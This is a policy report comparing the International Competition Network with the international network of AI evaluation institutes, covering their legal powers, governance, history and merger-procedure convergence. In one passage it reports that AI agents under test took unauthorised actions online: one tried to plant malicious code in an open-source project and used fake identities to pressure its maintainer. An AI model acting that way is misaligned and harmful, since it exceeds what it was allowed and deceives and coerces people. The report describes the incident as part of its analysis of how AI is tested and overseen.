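# What networks of competition authorities can teach AI safety institutes about working across borders

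## What competition authorities and AI safety institutes do

Competition authorities are public agencies that enforce antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the capabilities and risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some governments use "security" or "standards" instead of "safety" in the name, so "AI institute" here refers to all of them. Both kinds of agency get their authority from the law of one jurisdiction but deal with companies that sell in many.

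Competition authorities have faced this mismatch for longer than AI safety institutes have. More than a hundred jurisdictions have a competition authority, and since 2001 these authorities have had a voluntary worldwide network, the International Competition Network (ICN), which is not based on a treaty. The AI institutes have a younger network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the AI network), in which they compare testing methods.

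### The three tasks of a competition authority

Most competition authorities review mergers, prosecute cartels and police dominant firms. The International Competition Network has a working group for each task, and calls the policing of dominant firms "unilateral conduct" work because it concerns what a powerful firm does on its own.

In merger review, the authority steps in before any harm has happened. It asks whether the combined company would face so little competition that it could raise prices or let quality slip. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US federal competition authorities, asked a court to stop the office-supply retailer Staples from buying its rival Office Depot. Plenty of other shops sold pens and paper, so the harm was not obvious. The Commission's lawyers used the companies' own pricing data to show that Staples charged more in cities where it had no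 competing superstore. The judge halted the deal, and the companies abandoned it.

A cartel is an agreement between competitors to fix prices, share out customers or limit output, usually in secret. In the early 1990s the American company Archer Daniels Midland and several Japanese and Korean producers fixed the world price of lysine, an additive in animal feed. Archer Daniels Midland pleaded guilty in the United States in 1996 and paid a $70 million fine for its part in the cartel. In 2000 the European Commission, which enforces competition law for the European Union, fined five lysine producers about €110 million for the harm in Europe.

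Dominance itself is lawful, since a company may win its market by making a better product. But the law forbids using that position to shut rivals out, which European lawyers call abuse of dominance and Americans call monopolisation. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own price-comparison service prominently in search results and pushing competing services down. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024.

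Competition authorities can usually compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions, and in cartel cases they can also search companies' offices. Their power to decide cases varies more. The European Commission can prohibit a merger or impose a fine itself, and the company can then challenge the decision in court. The American authorities generally have to persuade a judge to block a merger.

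### Why one merger can need clearance in many countries

States apply their competition law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. The classic statement of this effects basis for jurisdiction comes from a 1945 American case against the Aluminum Company of America. A Canadian aluminium company had joined European producers in an agreement, made outside the United States, to limit output. Judge Learned Hand held that American law applied to such an agreement if its members intended to affect imports into the United States and did so. Other governments objected for decades, but many later adopted some version of the rule. In 1996 the European Commission prohibited a merger between the South African platinum businesses of the mining companies Gencor and Lonrho. An EU court upheld the prohibition in 1999 because the merger would foreseeably have had an immediate and substantial effect in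 Europe.

For ordinary mergers, legislators apply this principle by setting turnover thresholds. Under the EU's main test, companies must notify a merger, wherever they are headquartered, if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million of turnover within the EU. Other countries set their own thresholds, so two manufacturers that sell in forty countries may have to file in a dozen or more. In the United Kingdom and Singapore, filing is voluntary, but the authority can open an investigation on its own initiative and prohibit the deal.

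Each competition authority assesses harm in its own market. A merger can be harmless in a country with six suppliers but harmful in a neighbouring country where the merging companies are the only two. Companies can seldom complete a global merger while leaving out one large market, so a single prohibition may end it. Authorities therefore have a practical reason to talk to each other even when no law requires it.

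### What an AI institute does

AI institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments define these models differently. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models", for which the government set a threshold of cyber capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that this threshold is classified and that the order contains no public definition of the term, so nobody can tell from public documents whether a model that counts as "frontier" in Brussels also counts in Washington.

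*AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, divides the institutes' work into evaluating AI systems, conducting basic research and passing information between governments, companies and the public. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, does all three. It tests leading models before and after release, funds outside research on safeguards, and informs policymakers in the UK and allied governments. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament in September that the government would consider whether its cyber-security rules should do more about increasingly autonomous AI systems, and that the institute would supply evidence. He also described the institute's relationships with counterparts abroad as part of the response, because no country can handle the risks alone (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial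 intelligence update*).

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. Evaluators might ask a model to break into a series of computer systems and count how many it breaches, or try to persuade it to comply with a dangerous request. The British government said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, that it would run its own evaluations because developers' tests followed no common standard of quality, and because tests that bear on national security require secret information that only governments hold.

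A test's result depends heavily on elicitation, the work of prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that the test shows what it can do. A model that fails a hacking task after one plain instruction may succeed with better software tools and twenty attempts. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough, so evaluators often remove obstacles. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards.

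Two institutes could also test nominally the same model and disagree because they had different access to it or received different versions. Evaluators with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, while those with white-box access can also examine its internal workings. Evaluators may receive the model before or after the developer has tuned its behaviour, and those two versions can act very differently.

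Thorough elicitation carries a risk that competition authorities do not face when they read a company's files. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents the UK institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them.

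Evaluation results also go out of date quickly. Narayan cited the institute's tests measuring the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably finish. That length had been doubling about every five months since late 2024. A competition authority normally decides on a merger once, but an AI institute that tests a model in January may need to test its successor by summer, and may have to revise the January result if someone finds a better way to equip the old model.

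### Who can compel whom

The two kinds of agency differ most in their legal powers. In each of the five jurisdictions below, the competition authority can compel evidence from companies, and can either penalise or prohibit unlawful conduct itself or ask a court to do so. Only one of the AI institutes, the EU's AI Office, has powers of that kind. The entries for Japan and Singapore describe the position in 2024, when CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* found that the AI Office was the only institute with regulatory powers.

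| Jurisdiction | Competition authority | AI institute | Institute's power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Trade Commission; Department of Justice | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | None; tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements |
| United Kingdom | Competition and Markets Authority | AI Security Institute | None; depends on developers' consent |
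| European Union | European Commission | AI Office, part of the Commission | Can demand information and apply sanctions |
| Japan | Japan Fair Trade Commission | Japan AI Safety Institute | No regulatory powers (2024) |
| Singapore | Competition and Consumer Commission | Digital Trust Centre | No regulatory powers (2024) |

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has changed its name twice. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). It has relied on voluntary cooperation throughout. NIST's official page of the same name lists voluntary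 agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations and help with voluntary standards. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all signed such agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The June 2026 order left this arrangement in place. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order provides for a voluntary framework for early government access to covered frontier models and cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence or pre-clearance. Participating developers are to offer access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to trusted partners. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that officials finalised the framework in August but had still not published it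 in September.

The AI Security Institute in Britain is now part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, but it still cannot compel developers to cooperate. It relies on the goodwill of the leading ones, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn that its early access to models has come under threat. Ministers have wavered over whether to change this voluntary arrangement. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would look at how operators could report serious AI incidents and near misses. In December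 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing. He argued in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) that companies in the United States and China develop most frontier AI, so Britain might lose access to it by legislating alone.

Competition authorities in mid-sized economies have a similar worry, since a company could in theory leave the market to escape a prohibition. Companies rarely do, because they have customers, staff and revenue there. It is unclear whether an AI developer would withhold a model from a country of nearly 70 million people over a testing requirement. The closest test is in the EU, where the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026 and cover foreign developers that put a model on the European market.

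Institutes without powers also have less freedom to criticise. Wählisch observes that an institute needs the developer's cooperation to run meaningful tests, so blunt public criticism could lose it access to the next model. Even when it finds a dangerous capability, it cannot necessarily make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. The one large exception to the need for consent is when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download and test the model, and NIST has assessed several Chinese models this way, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

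CFG instead argued that a body that enforces the law may struggle to win companies' trust, and that the EU might do better to leave risk assessment to a separate scientific institution. Competition authorities give some reason to doubt this, since they have combined investigation and enforcement for decades and companies still volunteer a great deal of information to them. But a merging company cooperates partly because it wants quick clearance. An AI developer in the United States or Britain needs no clearance to release a model, and even the EU's AI Act requires no prior approval for a general-purpose one. The power to fine developers would not by itself give them the same incentive to cooperate.

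### Treaties, soft law and two kinds of convergence

States that want their agencies to act alike can sign a treaty, which binds them under international law. They can also rely on soft law, which consists of standards that participants adopt and expect each other to follow, although no court will enforce them. The ICN's recommended practices, which members adopt by consensus, are soft law. Officials often write such standards in agency networks, where they deal directly with their counterparts abroad instead of going through foreign ministries. Each agency still applies its own country's law.

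The ICN's stated mission includes proposals for "procedural and substantive convergence". Procedural convergence means that agencies adopt more similar rules for handling cases, such as when companies must file, how long a review lasts and who gets a hearing. Substantive convergence means that they adopt more similar tests for deciding cases, especially for what counts as harm. Either can happen without the other. Two authorities may review the same merger on the same timetable and question the same customers, yet reach different decisions because one is worried about higher prices next year and the other about losing a rival that might have emerged in ten years.

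Evaluations also involve both procedure and substance. Procedural questions include when a developer hands over a model, how long the institute keeps it, and what goes into the report. How much help a model must give a would-be attacker before it is too dangerous to release is a question of substance. Elicitation is hard to classify because the number of attempts a model gets, or the tools it may use, looks like a procedural detail but can determine whether the model crosses that threshold.

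The institutes also differ in how much they want common rules. NIST tasks CAISI with representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and describes its own part in the AI network as a way to further technical practices that promote innovation and reflect American values. That leaves much more room for agreement on how to measure a model than on when a government should stop one.

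The comparison raises the questions of what competition authorities brought closer together without a treaty and whether the same method would work for AI evaluations.

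## How the two networks were founded and are run

Competition authorities founded the ICN only after governments and scholars had tried for half a century to agree on binding global competition rules. No similar effort preceded the AI network, which ministers launched in May 2024, six months after Britain and the United States announced the first AI institutes.

### Failed attempts at binding competition rules

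In March 1948, 53 governments signed the Havana Charter, which would have created an International Trade Organization. One chapter obliged members to act against business practices that restrained competition in international trade, such as price-fixing and the division of markets. A government could complain to the organisation, which would investigate and recommend remedies. The US Congress never approved the charter, and the Truman administration stopped seeking its approval in 1950. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a narrower deal that governments had meant as a stopgap, remained in force, but it did not include the competition chapter.

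*In the absence of global antitrust law* (Lucey, 2021) describes how the idea returned in the 1990s. In 1993 a group of scholars, the International Antitrust Working Group, presented a Draft International Antitrust Code to the head of GATT. Countries that joined would have had to write minimum rules into their national law, and an international authority could have gone to national courts when a government failed to enforce them. GATT's members never adopted the code. The European competition commissioner then appointed a group of experts, who discussed a world code applied by a single authority but thought it unrealistic in the short or medium term. In 1995 they made a more modest proposal for closer agreements between pairs of countries and for common principles that a core group would accept under the new World Trade Organization (WTO), with a procedure for settling disputes.

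In Singapore in December 1996, WTO members set up a working group on trade and competition on the EU's initiative. The European Commission wanted the group to examine whether every member could commit to having and enforcing a competition law. American officials were sceptical, partly because the WTO had little antitrust expertise. In 2001 ministers in Doha agreed that negotiations would begin after their next conference, in Cancún, if members reached "explicit consensus" on how to conduct them. The Cancún conference collapsed in September 2003 without that consensus, and in July 2004 the WTO's General Council dropped competition from its work programme.

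### From an advisory committee to the ICN

By then American officials had helped to build an alternative. In November 1997 the US attorney general, Janet Reno, and the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, Joel Klein, had set up the International Competition Policy Advisory Committee, with ten experts from law, business and universities. In its final report, in February 2000, the committee recommended a "Global Competition Initiative" where officials, companies and non-governmental organisations could discuss antitrust. Its members would run it, with few staff. According to Lucey, two of the committee's leaders later explained that they had avoided the words "agency" and "organisation" because these suggested something expensive and would have drawn attention away from the initiative's purpose and towards its structure.

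Mario Monti, the European competition commissioner, endorsed the idea. In February 2001 the International Bar Association, a worldwide body of lawyers, brought together more than forty senior officials and practitioners to examine it. Antitrust officials from 14 jurisdictions launched the network that October under its present name. Accounts differ slightly on how many agencies took part. *The International Competition Network* (2004), by Kraus and Coppola, two officials of the US Federal Trade Commission, gives 16, while Coppola's *One network's effect* (2011) gives 15.

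The founders deliberately left out much of what had made the earlier projects contentious. An American official promised that the new body would be "all antitrust, all the time", so it would stay out of trade disputes. The founders also opened membership to any jurisdiction with a competition law and a means of enforcing it, whereas the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where competition officials already met, gave full participation only to developed countries. The ICN grew to 85 agencies from 76 jurisdictions by 2004, and to 117 agencies from 103 jurisdictions by 2011. It now has more than 140 member agencies (ICN, 2026), which come from 130 countries, according to SunStar's *PH to host major int'l competition confab in 2026* (2025).

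### How the ICN works

The ICN's members are agencies rather than states, and foreign ministries have no seat. Under the ICN's *Operational Framework* (2025), a competition authority applies by sending a letter accepting the network's mission. A country with two national authorities, such as the United States, can have two members. All members have equal status, and each decides for itself whether to follow the network's recommendations.

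A steering group of up to 21 agencies, sometimes with two more, sets priorities and approves finished work. It serves for one year. The outgoing group proposes the next one, and the whole membership confirms it by consensus at the annual conference. The steering group also decides by consensus, which it defines as almost all members either supporting a proposal or abstaining. A single objector can record its dissent but cannot block a decision.

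Most of the work takes place in five working groups. They cover mergers, cartels, unilateral conduct, advocacy (persuading the rest of government to take competition seriously) and how to run an effective agency. Up to four agencies co-chair each group for staggered three-year terms, so no more than two leave in the same year. If a group cannot reach consensus, it can set out the different views in its publications.

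The officials work alongside non-governmental advisers, including private lawyers, economists, academics and representatives of business and consumer groups. These advisers pay their own expenses and may not speak for the ICN. Member agencies nominate them, some through open recruitment. In April 2026, for example, France's Autorité de la concurrence published a *Call for expressions of interest*, inviting experts in competition law and economics to apply for the three ICN years up to 2029.

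The ICN's recent rewrite of a chapter in its cartel enforcement manual illustrates the sequence. The chapter covers raids, which are surprise searches of company premises, and the old version dated from 2009. According to the ICN's *Statement of Achievements 2024/2025* (2025), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority led the rewrite with five other agencies, including those of Brazil, Mexico and Spain. They consulted the cartel working group twice and also consulted the outside advisers. In March 2025, in time for the annual conference in May, the steering group approved the new chapter, which no agency has to use. In June the British authority held a webinar at which officials from South Korea, Mexico, Spain and Zambia described their experience of raids.

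The ICN has no headquarters or permanent staff. One steering-group agency oversees the secretariat for a renewable two-year term, and others share the work of managing the website, preparing meetings, running the selection of office-holders and asking members for contributions. Members give money or staff time as their own rules allow. The agency that hosts a conference pays for the venue, some meals and interpretation, and a limited fund helps eligible members travel. The steering group must approve any private sponsorship.

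### The ICN at 25

The Philippine Competition Commission hosted the ICN's 25th annual conference in Manila in May 2026. Andrea Marván, the head of Mexico's competition authority, had become chair a year earlier. Her predecessor, Andreas Mundt of Germany's Bundeskartellamt, had held the post since 2013. The framework limits a chair to two terms of two years. Marván wants to open leadership posts to every willing agency "regardless of their size, age or experience", according to a plan published by the ICN (2025).

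Italy's competition authority now leads the ICN's secretariat. According to the ICN's list of office-holders, it has support from the competition authorities of Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and from the US Federal Trade Commission.

The two American agencies held fewer leading posts in the ICN in 2025–26 than in the previous year. In 2024–25 the Department of Justice co-chaired the cartel working group, while the Federal Trade Commission helped lead projects on mergers, enforcement cooperation and the overlap between competition and privacy law. In 2025–26, according to the ICN's *Statement of Achievements 2025/2026* (2026), neither agency co-chaired any of the five main working groups. The Department of Justice co-chaired a framework on fair procedure with the German and Polish authorities, and the Federal Trade Commission was one of five agencies on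 the cooperation project. Britain's authority had taken over a group for agency technologists that the Federal Trade Commission founded in 2023. Both American agencies appear on the ICN's steering-group list.

This does not show that the United States is withdrawing, because co-chairs have to step down after three years and the framework favors agencies that have not recently held a post. But the network no longer depends on American leadership to produce its work. In the same year, the French authority led the work on the ICN's first guidance on interim measures, the temporary orders an authority can impose before it finishes a case.

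### How the AI network began

Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network there. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how ministers settled the membership. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul, but in September Raimondo and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced a list of ten members that left them out and added Kenya. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU, while France has its own seat. The other members are Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

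When the members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, they had agreed on broad aims but few rules. The Seoul statement listed things they "may" do together, such as coordinating research and developing tests, but set no specific goals or mechanisms. Just before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, noted that the network had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. They considered it more a gathering of separate bodies than a single organization.

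Adan and colleagues proposed a more formal structure. Countries with established institutes would be voting core members, those at an earlier stage would be non-voting associates, and companies could only observe. A small secretariat would have permanent seats for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and rotating seats for others. This would be more hierarchical than the ICN, where a new authority in a small country has the same status as the European Commission. The argument for tiers is that some evaluations involve classified information or dangerous techniques, which members with weak computer security could leak. The ICN mainly produces public documents, so it can admit almost any authority without that risk.

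The AI network remains small. It still had the same ten members in July 2026, when they met industry leaders and civil society organisations in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, the meeting coincided with the completion of the network's first best-practice document, and members planned to turn next to evaluating AI agents.

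### Why the AI network dropped "safety"

The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, and the American one dropped "safety" in June. At a meeting in Vancouver that summer, members discussed renaming the network. The head of the South Korean institute told the news service MLex that the change did not go through because some members opposed it (Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). The members agreed to keep working together even though their governments' approaches were diverging. The Australian government, reporting on the meeting, still described the network's purpose as "international cooperation on AI safety".

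In December the members met again in San Diego, hosted by the American institute, and adopted the new name. It refers to "measurement, evaluation and science" and contains neither "safety" nor "security". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a matter of priorities, with members wanting the science of measurement to keep up with the technology. Narayan, the AI minister, linked the work to public trust, which the government considers necessary for people to adopt AI. The announcement does not mention the earlier disagreement.

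American officials explained their institute's change in more political terms. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it, he complained that regulation in the name of national security had held innovators back. He told the institute to develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the institute's work in the network as following that direction. Critics of the national changes worried about what the institutes would stop doing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the renamed UK institute would no longer look at bias in AI systems.

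The network's new name fits work that members were already doing, since they had planned joint evaluations from the start. But it also marks a narrower purpose. In 2024, Adan and colleagues hoped the network would help define a good company safety framework (a developer's published plan for reducing severe risks), a task that goes beyond measurement.

The United Kingdom took over from the United States as the network's leading member and is its coordinator for 2026. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the coordinator's main task that year is to turn shared lessons into detailed guidance.

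### The two networks compared

| | ICN | AI network |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Any agency that enforces competition law; more than 140 so far | Institutes and other government bodies from ten members, unchanged since 2024 |
| Who sets the agenda | A steering group that members confirm every year | Members at their meetings, with the UK as coordinator in 2026 |
| Who pays | Members contribute; the host pays for each event | Members host meetings; Adan and colleagues proposed a joint fund in 2024 |
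| What role companies have | Their lawyers, economists and trade associations can advise and help to draft | Industry representatives attend some meetings and discuss open questions |
| How secure members are against a change of government | Most have a basis in law, though legislators can replace them and governments can change their leaders | Most depend on ministers' support; the EU's AI Office has duties under the AI Act |

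The last row matters most for the AI network's future. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others asked Congress to establish the US institute in law before the end of the year, but Congress did not. The next administration was therefore able to change the institute's name and purpose without new legislation, and the network changed its own name six months later.

A statute gives an agency only partial protection. In 2025, Mexico's legislature abolished its autonomous competition commission and replaced it with one attached to the economy ministry. Marván headed the old commission when she became chair of the ICN, and went on to lead the new commission. The ICN carried on as before. Because it has more than 140 members, a change at one agency disrupts it much less than it would a network of ten that the American and British institutes have led in turn.

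### What the ICN gained and lost by staying informal

The ICN's structure let its founders move quickly. The network adopted guiding principles for merger review in September 2002, less than a year after its launch, whereas the WTO working group met from 1997 to 2003 without negotiations starting. Even EU governments, which already shared a court and a body of competition law, took decades to agree on their first merger regulation. Officials in the ICN's merger procedures subgroup talked by phone every week and could publish without waiting for a treaty to be ratified. Because the standards were voluntary, the officials could also endorse ones that some of their own countries did not yet meet.

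The officials who would use the standards wrote them together with practitioners who dealt with the agencies every week. Coppola argues that the personal contacts this created made it easier for agencies to work together on cases. Attendance suggests that members found the network useful. About 50 jurisdictions sent someone to the annual conference in 2004, and 92 of 103 did in 2011. Critics of such networks call them talking shops. David Lewis, who chaired South Africa's Competition Tribunal and once chaired the ICN's steering group, accepted the description but said the talking had made his country's authorities better enforcers. However, Coppola, Kraus and Lewis all helped to run the ICN, so none of them is a neutral judge of it.

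The head of an agency in an informal network can agree to a standard but usually cannot change the law at home. Brazil's agencies, for example, accepted the ICN's advice on which mergers companies should have to report, but then had to ask the legislature to amend the rules. This would limit the AI institutes less as long as they stick to testing methods, which they can usually change themselves. It would limit them much more if they tried to agree on when a government should restrict a model.

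Members have equal status but not equal influence. In 2004, 13 of the 85 agencies took an active part in the merger procedures subgroup, which wrote standards for all of them. English is the working language, and an agency that wants to contribute in another language pays for the translation. Conferences are expensive to host. Coppola reports that critics also fear that strong states use such networks to export their rules to weaker ones, and that officials can make policy in them without democratic control. The rules on rotating posts and Marván's plan to open up leadership partly address the unequal influence, but an agency with few staff may still be unable to spare anyone to lead a project.

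Private advisers had unusual influence in that subgroup. According to Kraus and Coppola, a core group of them wrote the first drafts of the merger standards, which officials then discussed before a wider circle of advisers commented. Many advisers knew firsthand what it cost to file a merger in a dozen countries, but their clients would also save money if the rules became lighter. Lucey, who has been an adviser since 2015, worries that people outside the network will think private lawyers and consultants have privileged access to agencies that may be investigating their clients. The ICN closes some conference sessions to advisers, but they still meet officials in smaller discussions and at social events.

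This problem could be worse for the AI network. Law firms advise many companies with different interests, but only a few developers build the most capable models, and most institutes depend on those developers for access. Adan and colleagues suggested limiting companies to observer status and to particular working groups for this reason. Excluding companies altogether would also have a drawback, because developers know things about testing their own models that the institutes need to learn.

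## How competition authorities agreed on merger procedures

Merger procedure is the ICN's best-documented success. Its members wrote thirteen recommended practices for handling merger filings, and in 2007, 2011 and 2016 officials and private lawyers counted how many jurisdictions followed them. National rules became much more alike over those years, but members had made less progress on the most important recommendation than their own answers suggested.

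### Sixty merger laws and no common filing rules

A handful of jurisdictions reviewed mergers in 1990, and about sixty did in 2000. Each legislature had decided for itself which mergers companies must report, when, and with what documents. Maria Coppola and Cynthia Lagdameo, lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission, call the result a "spaghetti bowl" of procedures in their chapter of *The International Competition Network at Ten* (ed. Paul Lugard, 2011).

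Some laws counted a company's worldwide sales, so a large multinational had to report its acquisitions even in countries they did not affect. About half the laws used tests such as market share. A company cannot calculate its market share without defining the market, and that definition is often the main dispute in a merger case. The EU gave companies seven days to file after they signed a binding agreement, which left them little time to coordinate the filing with those in other countries.

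Authorities suffered as well. According to *Surveying the Surveys*, by Anderson and Culliford, many received filings for deals with little or no connection to their territory, and clashing timetables made it harder for them to work together on the deals that mattered. Anderson and Culliford, who have helped to revise the ICN's merger standards, also point out that procedure affects far more companies than the legal test for harm does. In 2019, about 78% of the mergers reported to the European Commission went through its simplified procedure because they raised no serious concern, but the companies still had to file and wait.

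### From survey to recommendation

Anderson and Culliford describe a working method that other ICN groups later copied. Officials first survey members and private advisers to find out what agencies do and why. They then write down the practices they can reach consensus on and press members to adopt them.

Fourteen agencies and more than thirty advisers worked on the merger practices. They drew heavily on earlier proposals, including a set of best practices from business groups and the report of the American advisory committee that had suggested the network. The first recommendations, on local nexus, thresholds and timing, date from September 2002. By mid-2005 there were thirteen. Each is a short rule followed by comments that explain it and sometimes allow exceptions. A separate set of practices covers how to judge a merger's effects.

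Germany, Italy, South Korea and Spain were leading participants while their own laws or procedures fell short of the text. The ICN has kept revising it, most recently in 2017 and 2018.

To promote the practices, the ICN held workshops, published a handbook and a self-assessment checklist, and commented on draft laws when members asked. Much of the persuasion happened within member countries. The German government cited the practices when it presented a bill to change its merger thresholds. Brazil's competition agency lobbied the country's legislature with a supporting letter from the chair of the ICN's steering group. In Belgium, the Competition Council used the practices to argue against a proposal to bring back a market-share threshold.

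### What the practices recommend

A merger has a local nexus if it has a significant and direct economic connection to the country that wants to review it. The ICN recommends that countries require a filing only when at least two of the merging companies have significant sales or assets there, or when the business being bought does. If a country looks only at the business being bought, it should set a substantially higher threshold. The buyer's local sales alone should not trigger a filing, and a country should not count the sales of the parts of the seller's group that are not being sold. Worldwide sales can be an additional condition but should not replace a local one. Thresholds for compulsory filing should use objective figures such as sales or assets.

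On timing, companies should be able to file as soon as they can show a good-faith intention to complete the deal, for example with a letter of intent. Most merger regimes are suspensive, meaning companies may not complete a deal until the authority has had time to review it. The ICN advises these regimes not to set a filing deadline, because companies already have good reason to file quickly.

Authorities should finish an initial review within six weeks, and an extended review within six months of the first filing. They should have a faster track for mergers that raise no real concern. If the waiting period ends and the authority has taken no formal action, the companies should be free to go ahead.

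Suppose a German pump manufacturer wants to buy a Danish company that makes greenhouse heaters. The German company sells €80 million worth of pumps a year in a distant country where the Danish company sells nothing. That country requires a filing whenever the merging companies' combined local sales exceed €50 million, so the pump sales alone trigger one. The companies cannot file until they sign a binding contract, and must then file within seven days. The law sets no deadline for the review. The companies therefore have to prepare a filing in a week and hold up the whole deal, even though the purchase does not change that country's market.

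Under the ICN's practices, the companies would not have to file there, because the Danish company has no local business. If it sold a significant quantity of heaters there, a filing would make sense. The companies could then file on the basis of a letter of intent, at the same time as they file in other countries, and could expect an answer within six weeks because the case is so simple.

Brazil required a merger filing from companies with sales of 400 million reais, and its authorities counted sales anywhere in the world. In 2005 its competition tribunal decided to count only sales in Brazil. According to a legal newsletter that Coppola and Lagdameo cite, this contributed to a 75% fall in the number of filings. In the Czech Republic, filings fell from 239 in 2003 to 56 in 2005 after the country changed its thresholds. But it also joined the EU in May 2004, which moved its largest cross-border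 mergers to the European Commission, so the new thresholds probably do not explain the whole fall.

### How many countries followed them

The three counts used different methods. The 2007 survey covered 57 members and asked about only some of the practices. In 2011 a small group of officials and private lawyers reviewed the rules of about 85 jurisdictions. For the third, the ICN sent a mostly yes-or-no checklist to every member with a merger law in February 2016, and 80 of 100 jurisdictions had replied by April, according to the ICN's *MWG N&P Recommended Practices Member Self-Assessment* (2017). Coppola and Lagdameo give most of the 2011 results as numbers of jurisdictions, which the table converts into percentages.

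| Practice | 2007 survey | 2011 review | 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing requires a local nexus | 69% | 40% of compulsory regimes (material nexus) | 91% |
| Companies can file on a good-faith intention | 57% | About 80% | 81% |
| No filing deadline | 59% of suspensive regimes | About 72% of all regimes | 81% of suspensive regimes |
| Thresholds use objective figures | 66% | About 56% of compulsory regimes | 70% |
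| Review ends within a fixed or determinable time | No data | 91% | 93% |
| Simple cases get a faster review | No data | At least 31% | 79% |

The 2011 review supports the members' own answers on timing. It found that 17 jurisdictions accepted a filing only after a binding agreement. The rest, about 80%, accepted one earlier, almost the same share as in 2016. This kind of rule is easy to check because a statute either requires a signed contract or does not.

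The figures for local nexus are much less consistent. In 2011 only 30 of 75 compulsory regimes had thresholds that the reviewers accepted as requiring a material nexus, far below what members reported before and after. The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap. The question in an earlier study, ICN (2005), was only whether a merger needed some local connection, such as activities in the country. Of the 43 jurisdictions with an answer, 35 (81%) required one, which is more than the 2007 survey found. The ICN's *Draft Self Assessment Tool* (2018) has separate questions on whether a local nexus is necessary and whether it has to be large enough to matter.

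The 2016 answers also contradict each other. Although 91% of respondents said that their thresholds required a substantial local nexus, 38% said that the buyer's local activities alone could trigger a filing. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 29% must have given both answers. Anderson and Culliford conclude that the 91% is somewhat overstated, especially as the survey question defined a local nexus as local activity by both companies or by the target. A narrow exception in the practices at the time may justify some of these answers. It covered cases such as a dominant local company buying a foreign firm that might have become its rival, but Coppola and Lagdameo had named only Austria and Serbia as countries that arguably met its conditions. Competition Policy International (2017) reported that the 2017 revision made clear that the buyer's activities alone were no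 longer sufficient.

The samples also differed, so the percentage could have risen without any country changing its law. About 18 of the 57 members in the 2007 survey lacked a local-nexus rule, and 20 jurisdictions did not reply in 2016. In principle, those 20 could have included all 18.

That is very unlikely, because many legislatures and agencies did change their rules. Coppola and Lagdameo counted 22 ICN members that added a material local nexus between 2001 and 2011. Thirteen dropped market-share or similar thresholds, 19 improved their rules on timing, and 27 their review periods. Only seven overhauled their merger law and kept or added a threshold that did not conform. These counts are better evidence of change than the surveys, since they refer to particular reforms in named countries.

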